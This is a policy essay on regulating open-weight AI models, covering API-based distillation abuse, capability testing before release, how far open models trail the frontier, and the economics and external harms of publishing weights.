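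Stout wants to police APIs instead of weights, because the companies that run APIs can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At about 670 exchanges each, a single account might look like an ordinary customer's, so the provider has to find links between accounts. Stout argues that restricting open models while tolerating weak API security would protect closed developers from the consequences of their failures.

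Better API security could slow foreign developers that copy American models, even though American law can't reach them directly. It would do nothing about a developer that trains a dangerous model without copying, or about people who already have the weights.

Lawmakers could also hurt small developers by treating all distillation as theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell tools for authorised distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* supports stopping the abuse of APIs but argues that distillation is essential for spreading AI through universities and the wider economy.

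### When an open-weight model fails its test

Suppose a start-up in Boston wants to publish a new model. Testers remove its refusals and find that it gives much better practical help with making a dangerous virus than any model people can already download, so it fails the government's biology test.

If the start-up sold access only through an API, it could screen biology questions, check who its customers were and ask for another test. The test in Anthropic's framework applies to the model as deployed, with its safeguards active, so the model might now pass. If the start-up published the weights, it would lose these safeguards, and the same model could fail. A rule that sets the same test for open and closed models would therefore stop some open releases.

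The start-up could try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines believes biology may suit this approach, because much of the knowledge consists of specific findings and protocols that a model learns from particular documents. But filtering out those documents would mean repeating the main training run, and a model that reasons well might work out some of what was missing. The start-up could also keep the model closed or let only verified biologists download it. If it refused all of these options, the regulator would have to forbid publication or allow the release of a model it considered dangerous. Forbidding publication would restrict release, even if only for one model, and would face the First Amendment objections that apply to any prior restraint.

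Errors in the test would also do more harm with open weights. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that the test fails 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average it would fail 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the failures would be mistakes. If a safe model failed, a closed developer would have to add unnecessary screening, but an open developer could be barred from releasing the model. The test would also pass one in ten dangerous models, and the government could later withdraw only the closed ones. A regulator would need to retest failed models more carefully and offer developers a quick appeal.

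Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds the same model. An American agency could probably still test it through an API before the weights were released, but couldn't forbid the release. It could warn the company that American hosts would have to refuse the model. This might worry a developer that wanted agreements with large hosts, as Moonshot does for K3, but would matter less to one that earned nothing from American hosts. If the company released the weights anyway, the rule would mostly keep the model from legitimate users, such as vaccine makers, and not from attackers.

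The Chinese government could stop the release, though under its draft export rules it would have to refuse a licence that is supposed to be automatic. Amodei and MacCarthy both rely on persuading China to cooperate. Just Security's proposal on market access suggests a neutral international testing agency whose results all governments would accept. This might help, since Beijing is unlikely to block a Chinese company's model because of an American agency's findings, but Beijing would still have to enforce the international agency's findings.

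Once the Hangzhou weights were public, blocking the Boston model would do little for safety, and the start-up could reasonably ask to publish after all. If the regulator agreed, the world's least careful developer would in effect set the American standard. If it refused, the start-up would lose users to the Chinese model.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly settle which answer is right. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that the Chinese release would clear the start-up. But its exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the release would not clear it.

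## Is the open release of powerful models inevitable?

The Boston regulator faced a hard choice only because a company in Hangzhou had published an equally dangerous model. If somebody will always publish such a model, a restriction on release mostly hurts the country that imposes it. Many people in the debate over open weights assume that somebody always will, but their evidence often supports a weaker claim.

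### Three claims about inevitability

The safest claim is that, in practice, nobody can take back weights that have been widely downloaded. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that "once a model has been downloaded, the developer cannot recall it".

A bolder claim is that a capability will eventually spread beyond the company that first developed it. In *AI is just software*, Albergotti (2026) writes of the leading American laboratories' advantage, "It was inevitable that others would catch up". But a company can catch up and keep its weights private. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, at least a dozen closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored higher than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by Moonshot in April. Four companies had therefore developed this level of capability without publishing those models' weights.

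The boldest claim for inevitability is that someone will always publish weights near the frontier. A 2026 blog post, *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, argues that "open source AI is too powerful, and too difficult to control" and concludes that it is coming whatever policymakers want. The post relies heavily on the failure of encryption controls in the 1990s. That failure is good evidence that governments struggle to suppress software people already have, but not that someone will pay to train the next frontier model and give it away.

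A developer that can't recall one model can still choose not to publish the next. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed after publishing GPT-2. Meta published its early Llama models but never released the weights of Behemoth, a much larger one, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Published weights do have a weaker effect on later releases, making the next one cheaper by giving other developers something to build on.

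Hedlin accepts that a model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, but doubts that American companies will publish frontier models without help. Some open-weight laboratories have struggled to raise money, so Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety.

The three claims also have different consequences for policy. If nobody can recall weights, a government that wants to restrict them has to act before publication. If capabilities spread, a government should use whatever time it has to prepare. Restricting release is futile only if somebody else will soon publish a comparable model.

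### What theories of technology can settle

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner partly defended this view. He thought inventions arrive in a fairly fixed order because each one depends on knowledge and manufacturing skills that earlier ones produced. As evidence, he noted that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps far beyond existing knowledge, and that experts can often predict roughly what will come next.

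Heilbroner's argument was about the general level of technology, and he thought society had much more influence over how people applied it. He also tied determinism to a particular period, in which capitalism had unleashed technical change while the institutions for controlling it were "still rudimentary". If he was right, some company was likely to build a model with Kimi K3's abilities around this time. But the company's decision to post the files is about how the technology is applied, where Heilbroner expected social choices to matter.

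The sociologist Donald MacKenzie was more sceptical in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his book about nuclear missile guidance. Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, the typical miss of an American land-based missile fell from a few kilometres to about a hundred metres. MacKenzie traced this improvement to particular organisations and what they wanted, rather than to natural progress. Air Force planners wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which requires a very close hit, and a laboratory at MIT had built its reputation on guidance systems that could keep improving. The Navy at first wanted its submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, and accepted less accuracy. Airlines bought related navigation equipment but cared more about reliability and cost, so the accuracy of that equipment improved much less.

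MacKenzie also thought that a technological trend can persist partly because engineers and their funders expect it to and work to keep up with it. Open-weight releases could persist in a similar way if every developer expects a rival to publish anyway and so sees little point in withholding its own weights.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009), sounds much more deterministic. He conjectures that if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This depends on continued effort, and training frontier models is expensive. Albergotti expects investment in very large models to shrink if the leading laboratories can't turn them into a business. That would slow progress but not end it,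 so Bostrom's condition would probably still be met.

But Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, and it requires only that someone obtain a capability, which can happen without an open release. He also thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should try to develop protective ones before dangerous ones. A government that delays a release to give defenders time is doing roughly what he recommends.

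In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that some technologies are hard to refuse largely because of military and economic competition. A state or company that rejects a powerful technology may lose to one that adopts it, so the survivors tend to be adopters. Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted guns for more than two centuries while they faced few foreign threats, but the country rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe expects determinism to hold best over long periods and large areas, where competition has time to take effect, so it is a poor guide to what one company will do next year.

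Competition of this kind gives states a strong reason to acquire powerful AI but much less reason to share it with their rivals, and military competition in particular favours secrecy. Economic competition can favour publication, since a company that is behind may gain users by giving its model away. Dafoe's mechanism therefore makes a capability much more likely to spread than to be published.

A determinist can still defend a conditional claim. If several rivals keep investing and training keeps getting cheaper, developers with a reason to publish their models will eventually be able to match the abilities of today's best closed models. At least one of them will then publish such a model, unless every government with authority over these developers prevents it. Even if this claim is true, the release could take several years, and by then the published model might be far behind the frontier.

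### How far behind the frontier are open models?

The best evidence that some developer will release open models near the frontier is that developers have kept doing so. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI thinks its methods probably understate what open models can do, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

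We can't assume that this narrowing will continue. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April. Barry's October figure, which is based on different tests, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models and gives no clear sign that the gap kept closing.

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. One reason for the difference is that CAISI tested a single model, while Epoch AI averaged over the most capable open models at each point. They also used different tests, and the lag varies by test. For example, open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test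 of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first date a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a combined index and the date the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November.

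| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
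| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The last row contains two figures because an open model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no better open model had appeared in between, the lag would have reached 195 days just before K3.1 Pro came out. The lag is shortest on release day, and that figure is the one to use for estimating how long defenders have, while the longer average lag is more useful for judging how good the available open models usually are.

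Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag would be longer than any of these figures if it were measured from the day a closed laboratory first had an ability.

The lag between closed and open models also depends on how reliably a model has to perform. According to UK AISI / CAISI, four public closed models completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, before K3 did. The two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one for K3. An open model can therefore already complete the attack, but not yet reliably enough for an attacker who needs it to work most of the time.

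Even with these uncertainties, the record favours the determinist view. In Raschka's data, which run from May 2024 to December 2026, several flagship open models were about two to six months behind at release. Different companies were near the front at different times. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot had the lead by mid-2026. When Meta turned to closed models, other companies took its place. Still, two and a half years is a short record, and most of the recent part comes from Chinese companies.

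### Cheaper training and more countries

Developers can now reach a given level of ability with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 took about 4×10^24, roughly a fifth as many, and scored 16 points higher on Epoch AI's index, where the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points. Epoch AI has also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

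In the same data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3×10^25 operations to train. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 got almost exactly the same score with about an eighth of the computing. This can't be a general trend, because at that rate the computing needed would fall more than 4,000-fold in a year. Some of the difference must come from the particular companies and how they trained their models. The estimates also leave out the computing used for failed experiments and for training any other model that a developer learned from.

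A simple calculation shows why cheaper training doesn't fully explain the short lags. Suppose that a developer has 1/R of the leader's computing, and that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year. If the developer did nothing except wait for training to get cheaper, it would match the leader's current model after

log R ÷ log k years.

With a tenth of the leader's computing (R = 10) and a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed (k = 3), catching up would take about 2.1 years. Open developers have usually needed only a few months, so they must be making up the difference through methods such as better designs, published research and distillation from closed models. Falling computing requirements therefore support the claim that capabilities spread, but they don't guarantee that an open model will stay close behind. That depends partly on methods that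 governments and closed companies can obstruct.

Many countries also have reasons to want open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. It argues that American controls "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed when people in so many countries adapt and improve published models.

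In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from March 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball describes another motive for releasing open models. Officials and civil society groups abroad have told him they fear that an American president, in a dispute with a country such as Brazil, might switch off public services that run on American closed models. Published weights would protect them from this. Ball and his host, Nathan Lambert, discuss possible funders for such models, including sovereign wealth funds, the United Arab Emirates and an international consortium. According to Ball, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers a consortium inevitable, but Ball has always doubted it.

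The demand for independence makes it likely that some good open models will exist, but not that they will be among the best in the world. A country that wants an open model may not be able to train one near the frontier. If its main fear is American control, it might also settle for a year-old model, as long as nobody can turn it off.

### Few developers, and they change their minds

Hedlin cites one count in which the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each. Even fewer developers could train a model near the frontier and might publish it.

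The claim that someone will always publish depends heavily on the number of capable developers. If each of ten such developers independently had a 20% chance of publishing a frontier-level model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. With two developers, it would be 36%.

Developers don't decide independently, though. In July 2026 Transpacifica observed that Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. The Chinese government has authority over all of these laboratories, and its draft export controls would let it block releases. If it did, having ten Chinese developers would make a release no more likely than having one. Since then, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines have all released large or capable open models, so the supply now depends less on Beijing's decision.

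Most of the leading models remain closed, and the companies that publish weights have repeatedly changed course. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that after its open-weight Llama models, Meta restructured its AI work and released closed models. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the small Muse Glimmer as a return to openness and promised the weights of a much larger model. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark on 15 October. The first closed version had come out about six months earlier.

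Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Speaking for the company, Alexandr Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, citing security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He also said he expects open-source AI to dominate the field. Both statements could be true if most people end up using models that are some way behind the best.

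Alibaba has been just as changeable. It kept its top model closed in the spring, then published the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 under a restrictive licence. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, a model of the same size, but kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. In early December, Alibaba published a much smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

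Both companies now seem to publish their smaller or older models and sell access to the best ones. @IT, summarising RedMonk's analysis, reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons for waiting have shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement. If this pattern spreads, developers will keep releasing open models but will choose to let them fall further behind the best models.

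Rising costs could also discourage companies from releasing open models. Ball thinks the world can't rely on companies to keep publishing out of goodwill. "There has to be a reason to do it," he says. Lambert doubts that the usual commercial reasons will still hold if models come to cost closer to a trillion dollars than a hundred million. In March, both expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, but it hadn't clearly done so by December. K3 and K3.1 Pro were both closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been. However, Ball's prediction was for the next five years, so it is too soon to judge it after nine months.

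The lag isn't fixed, and may also depend on government policy and closed developers' account security. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese models, which had been three to six months behind, could fall up to nine months behind. It attributed this to tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and closed developers' better defences against distillation. The nine months are a projection, and Raschka's measurement a week later still showed a gap of about three months, but Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

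Even so, open release near the frontier may continue. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights. A capability becomes public as soon as one developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, no matter how many others withhold theirs.

### What stopping a developer achieves

Suppose that a closed model has a new and dangerous ability, and that three other developers would publish weights with the same ability after 4, 7 and 12 months. The public gets the ability at the earliest of these dates:

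T = min(4, 7, 12) = 4 months.

A government can delay this only by stopping whoever would be next to publish.

| Developers stopped | First publication | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | None |
| The one ready at 4 months | Month 7 | 3 months |
| The one ready at 7 months | Month 4 | None |
| The ones ready at 4 and 7 months | Month 12 | 8 months |
| All three | When a fourth developer is ready | Unknown |

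The second developer's case shows that even a strict restriction can be useless. If the developer ready at four months is in China and the one ready at seven months is in the United States, an American ban on release would not delay open access. If China had already stopped its developer, the same ban would add five months of delay. The value of each country's rule depends on what the other does, which is a better argument for an agreement between them than for either abandoning restrictions.

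The real figures for December 2026 are similar to the simplest case. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese weights had been available, the open frontier would have been 84 days further back by this measure. The difference would have been larger a few days earlier, before Amazon published Ergo.

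The example assumes that stopping one developer doesn't affect the others, which is often untrue. The developer ready at seven months may be planning to build on the weights the first publishes at four. In that case, stopping the first would also slow the second, and the delay would be longer than three months. Or the second might hurry, because it could now be the first to offer the ability for free. If the first developer sells access to its model instead of publishing it, others can still try to distil it.

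A government also rarely knows when another developer will release a comparable model. It might think that blocking a release gains eight months when an unknown company is about to publish. Such mistakes become more likely as training gets cheaper, because more developers can build a comparable model and release it unexpectedly.

### When is a delay worth having?

A delay of a few months is valuable mainly if someone uses it. Let D be the damage that attackers would do if the weights came out today. Suppose that each month of preparation removes a share r of the remaining damage, and that each month without the model costs its legitimate users c. The net gain from a delay of d months is then

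D × (1 − (1 − r)^d) − c × d.

In an invented example, D is $10 billion and c is $0.5 billion. If preparation removes 10% of the remaining damage each month, a three-month delay gains about $1.2 billion and an eight-month delay about $1.7 billion. If it removes only 5%, the three-month delay roughly breaks even and the eight-month delay loses about $0.6 billion. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how fast defenders work. A longer delay isn't always better, because the easy fixes come first while the costs continue.

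Hacking is a fairly good case for briefly delaying open release, because software fixes can be quick, though users also have to receive them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but hadn't yet reached users. The months before a capable open model appears are much more useful if software companies spend some of them getting published fixes to users faster.

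There is also a case for waiting until a harm appears before restricting anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first small one. Alexander expects criminals to use open weights for serious hacking, and governments to respond by banning the weights long before the internet collapses. He would save political effort for dangers that give no warning, and let supporters of open weights try to prove him wrong in the meantime. He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, where he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and provoke a response.

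Nobody can recall released weights, which weakens Alexander's argument. A ban after the first disaster would stop the next model but leave the one that contributed to the disaster in circulation. That is tolerable if abilities grow gradually, since the model already out would be only slightly dangerous, but much less tolerable if they jump, as hacking ability did in April. Alexander admits that biology poses a related problem, because attacks are so rare that none might happen while AI is still only slightly helpful to attackers.

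A short delay makes most sense when a government is unsure how dangerous a model is and can find out quickly. If three months of testing show that the model is harmless, users have lost only three months of access, whereas nobody can undo a premature release. This argument doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because eventually another month of testing would reveal too little to justify the delay.

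Preparing for biological threats is harder, because vaccines can take years to develop. A delay of three months, or even eight, would be too short for that, but governments could use it for quicker measures, such as tighter checks on companies that sell dangerous materials. To delay release by years, governments would have to stop every developer able and willing to publish, including new ones that emerged as training became cheaper.

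## If government does nothing, has the market chosen?

If government stops no developer, each company decides whether to publish its weights. The result is not simply the market's choice, because many of the companies that publish weights are trying to sell something else, some have state support, and a release can harm people who had no part in making or using the model. Stout argues that if customers leave closed models for free ones, the market has decided that the closed models aren't worth their price, and he may be right about the customers.

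### Why companies give away expensive models

Nobody pays to download weights, so a developer that publishes them must expect some other benefit. Nvidia's is the simplest. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, and the seller of one gains when the other gets cheaper. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models. An open-weight model is free to download but not to run, and the cost of running it rises with use, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson explains in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*

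Suppose a closed developer charges $1 for a batch of answers that costs 50 cents to compute. A cloud company running an equally good open-weight model has no training costs to recover and might charge 60 cents. A customer who still spends $1 now gets 1.67 batches, and spending on computing rises from 50 to 83 cents. Some of that money goes to Nvidia regardless of who published the model. If the customer buys only one batch and saves the difference, Nvidia earns no more than before.

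Customers seem to be buying more. On OpenRouter, the average price of a paid token fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, but spending rose 7.6-fold because customers used 44 times as many tokens, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Better models and new customers probably account for much of the growth. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in the same story, thinks open models may bring work to a company's cloud service and hardware but considers lasting revenue from them uncertain.

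Moonshot had too little computing power to serve its customers and stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described this to Scientific American as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity". Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access, and K3's licence lets it negotiate terms with large hosts.

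American chip controls contributed to this shortage, so Washington made publication more attractive to a company it later threatened with sanctions. But the shortage doesn't explain why Chinese laboratories started publishing. Lambert, who has visited several of them, thinks they originally did it to get users, attention and feedback, especially from companies around San Francisco. A little-known foreign company may find it easier to persuade an American business to download its model than to send it private data.

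Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. Earlier that year he told investors that researchers like working on open systems, which helped Meta recruit them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each, so openness evidently hadn't attracted enough of them.

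Meta's reasons became weaker when it began selling access to its best models, since giving those away would undercut its revenue after all.

### How much is Chinese state policy?

In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They say that China's State Council ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares this with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. On this account, China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and benefits from the dependence.

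The Chinese state could gain even if Moonshot never makes a profit. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI. Using the models in this way generates specialised data that could improve later systems. This benefit doesn't require foreign users to send any data to China.

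Lambert sees less central direction. He thinks most Chinese laboratories mainly want to build the best model they can, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and he knew of no senior Chinese leader who had publicly discussed open-source AI before Xi's speech in July. The two accounts are compatible if officials adopted and subsidised a practice that companies had begun for their own reasons. That would also explain why Alibaba could keep some of its best models closed. Meinhardt and colleagues found several commercial strategies among Chinese developers and were unsure whether any would work in the long run.

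### What buyers choose

Many American companies want Chinese developers' models, whatever the developers' motives. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported spending at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models. These details come from the congressional investigation, as reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

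The report's OpenRouter figure is one measure of demand, and others give quite different impressions. The table combines that figure, as given by Uren (2026), with data from UA.News and TechCentral.ie. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* covers a similar service run by the American company Vercel.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American tokens on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% open-weight |
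| Tokens on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% open-weight, up from 13% in April |
| Spending on Vercel | August 2026 | 14% open-weight |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | Two weeks to early December 2026 | 75% Chinese, 17% American |
| AI app downloads | Third quarter of 2026 | 81% American |
| Visits to American and Chinese AI websites | August 2025 | More than 90% American |

The last three rows divide models by country, so they don't show how many are open. The website figure is also more than a year old.

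Vercel's customers sent 56% of their tokens to open-weight models but spent 86% of their money on closed ones. On average, they paid about 7.8 times as much per token for closed models. Anthropic received 64% of the spending. Many customers seem to use cheap models for large amounts of routine work and pay for closed ones when they need better results. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, because one model may use many more than another to finish the same task.

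JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) cautions that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the big cloud providers rather than through OpenRouter. OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year JDN studied, probably because its customers mostly use OpenAI's own API. The congressional report warns of the opposite error, that OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models by missing private copies, and nobody knows which error is larger.

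Companies can also get stuck with a model they chose freely. The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became so common in American phone networks that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model therefore looks much easier than replacing phone equipment, provided the company knows which model it is using. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model only after an outside developer identified it.

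### Would open weights stop investment?

Dean Ball thinks what buyers want today could damage the industry's future. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made his case on X the day after K3's launch. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage companies from investing in the next frontier model.

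According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball later argued that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models. If a free model soon matches every new closed one, investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. Lambert agrees with this mechanism and says that closed laboratories earn less profit to reinvest and find it harder to raise money because investors value them less.

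Suppose training a model costs $4 billion, and the model earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. With a six-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $2 billion, but with a three-month lead it loses $1 billion. If enough customers stay for the developer to keep a quarter of its monthly earnings for a year after a three-month lead ends, it earns another $3 billion and makes a profit of $2 billion overall.

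Vercel's figures suggest that many customers do stay with closed models. In August these models still received most of the spending, although good open-weight models were available at a fraction of the price. This weakens Ball's argument but does not refute it, because investors care about future profits and the open-weight share of tokens had quadrupled in four months.

Ball also claims that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the government supplying AI as "digital public infrastructure". He called this "a dystopian hellscape". If no company can recover the cost of training, someone else has to pay for it, and a government is an obvious candidate.

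### Stout's reply

Stout answers that Ball is describing ordinary competition. If an open model can nearly match the frontier within a few quarters, parts of the model business are becoming a commodity, meaning that buyers can easily substitute one seller's product for another's. Stout qualifies this with Ben Thompson's point that tokens from different models aren't interchangeable and customers care about the cost of finishing a task. A closed developer could therefore keep its customers by being more efficient, even if rivals copied its models.

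Stout thinks Ball's use of the word "communism" also confuses two meanings of "public". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. Published weights nearly meet this definition. But a public good doesn't have to come from the state, and private companies and volunteers already supply much open-source software.

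Stout's main example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does but didn't end investment in computing. Companies built Android phones and cloud services on it and made their money from those. Something similar has happened with open-weight models. Cursor, for example, builds on a Chinese model, and in August SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in a deal that valued it at $60 billion.

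Linux is a weaker precedent for frontier training than for businesses built on a model. Thousands of programmers and companies can each improve a small part of Linux at modest cost, but one company has to pay for most of a training run before it has anything to share. Nvidia or Amazon might pay because cheap models help it sell something else, though Lambert doubts that such reasons will hold if training becomes far more expensive.

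Stout also says that if customers refuse to pay extra for the frontier, the market has decided that it isn't worth the price. This overlooks that customers might pay for a better model next year but still prefer a free copy of today's best one. If every developer expects rivals to match a better model quickly, none may build it, even if customers want it. Governments grant patents partly to address the same problem with other inventions.

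Ball's argument about investment is therefore plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown. His prediction about the state is much weaker, because it requires private investment to collapse and a government to replace it. Companies could instead withhold their best models, as Meta and Alibaba already do at times, or the frontier could advance more slowly. Less investment would also slow open developers that learn from closed models, which would help closed companies keep their lead.

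The prediction is still partly right, since Hedlin and the congressional committees want public support for American open models. But subsidising several competing developers doesn't make a government the sole supplier of AI, just as funding medical research doesn't make it the sole supplier of medicine.

Slower progress might also be good. Lambert expects open weights to reduce investment somewhat, though not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the reduction because it would give people more time to deal with dangerous new abilities and leave less power with a few laboratories.

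Stout thinks the better complaint against Chinese developers concerns trade. Under trade law, a state-backed company is dumping if it sells below cost and damages another country's industry. But a company that sells at a loss to drive out competitors usually has to recoup the money by raising prices later, and Stout doubts that anyone who gives weights away could raise prices this way. The committees reply that the companies have started trying to, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a licence can make the next model expensive, but customers can keep using older models under their original terms or switch to another developer's. So the developer would have trouble raising prices much unless its rivals did the same.

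### The interests of each side

Almost everyone in July's dispute favoured a policy that would help their business. Ball's employer, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models. Il Foglio's *The Chinese AI model and the real questions to ask* (2026) suggests that Ball was worried less by Chinese technology than by the economic model it was creating.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed worries about Chinese models and told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to CNAS (2026). Excellent free models help Nvidia sell chips. CNAS also notes that the industry's July letter never mentions China, although a Chinese model had prompted the dispute. In *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the investment firm Foundation Capital acknowledges that open models are crucial for the start-ups it backs.

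These interests don't always predict a company's position. OpenAI signed the July letter about a week after Ball's post, and Microsoft helped lead the campaign for open weights even though it had invested heavily in OpenAI. Lambert, who used to build open models at a research institute, thinks developers have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and competitors have reasons to exaggerate the risks. He wants people with no large financial stake to measure both.

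None of these companies would bear most of the losses if a published model helped someone attack a hospital or a bank.

### Harm to people outside the market

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality if it falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a developer publishes a model and gains 100 in new customers and publicity, while users gain 300. Strangers face an expected loss from attacks that the release makes possible. In the table, this loss is 200 for one model and 500 for another.

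| | Less dangerous model | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +100 | +100 |
| Users | +300 | +300 |
| Strangers | −200 | −500 |
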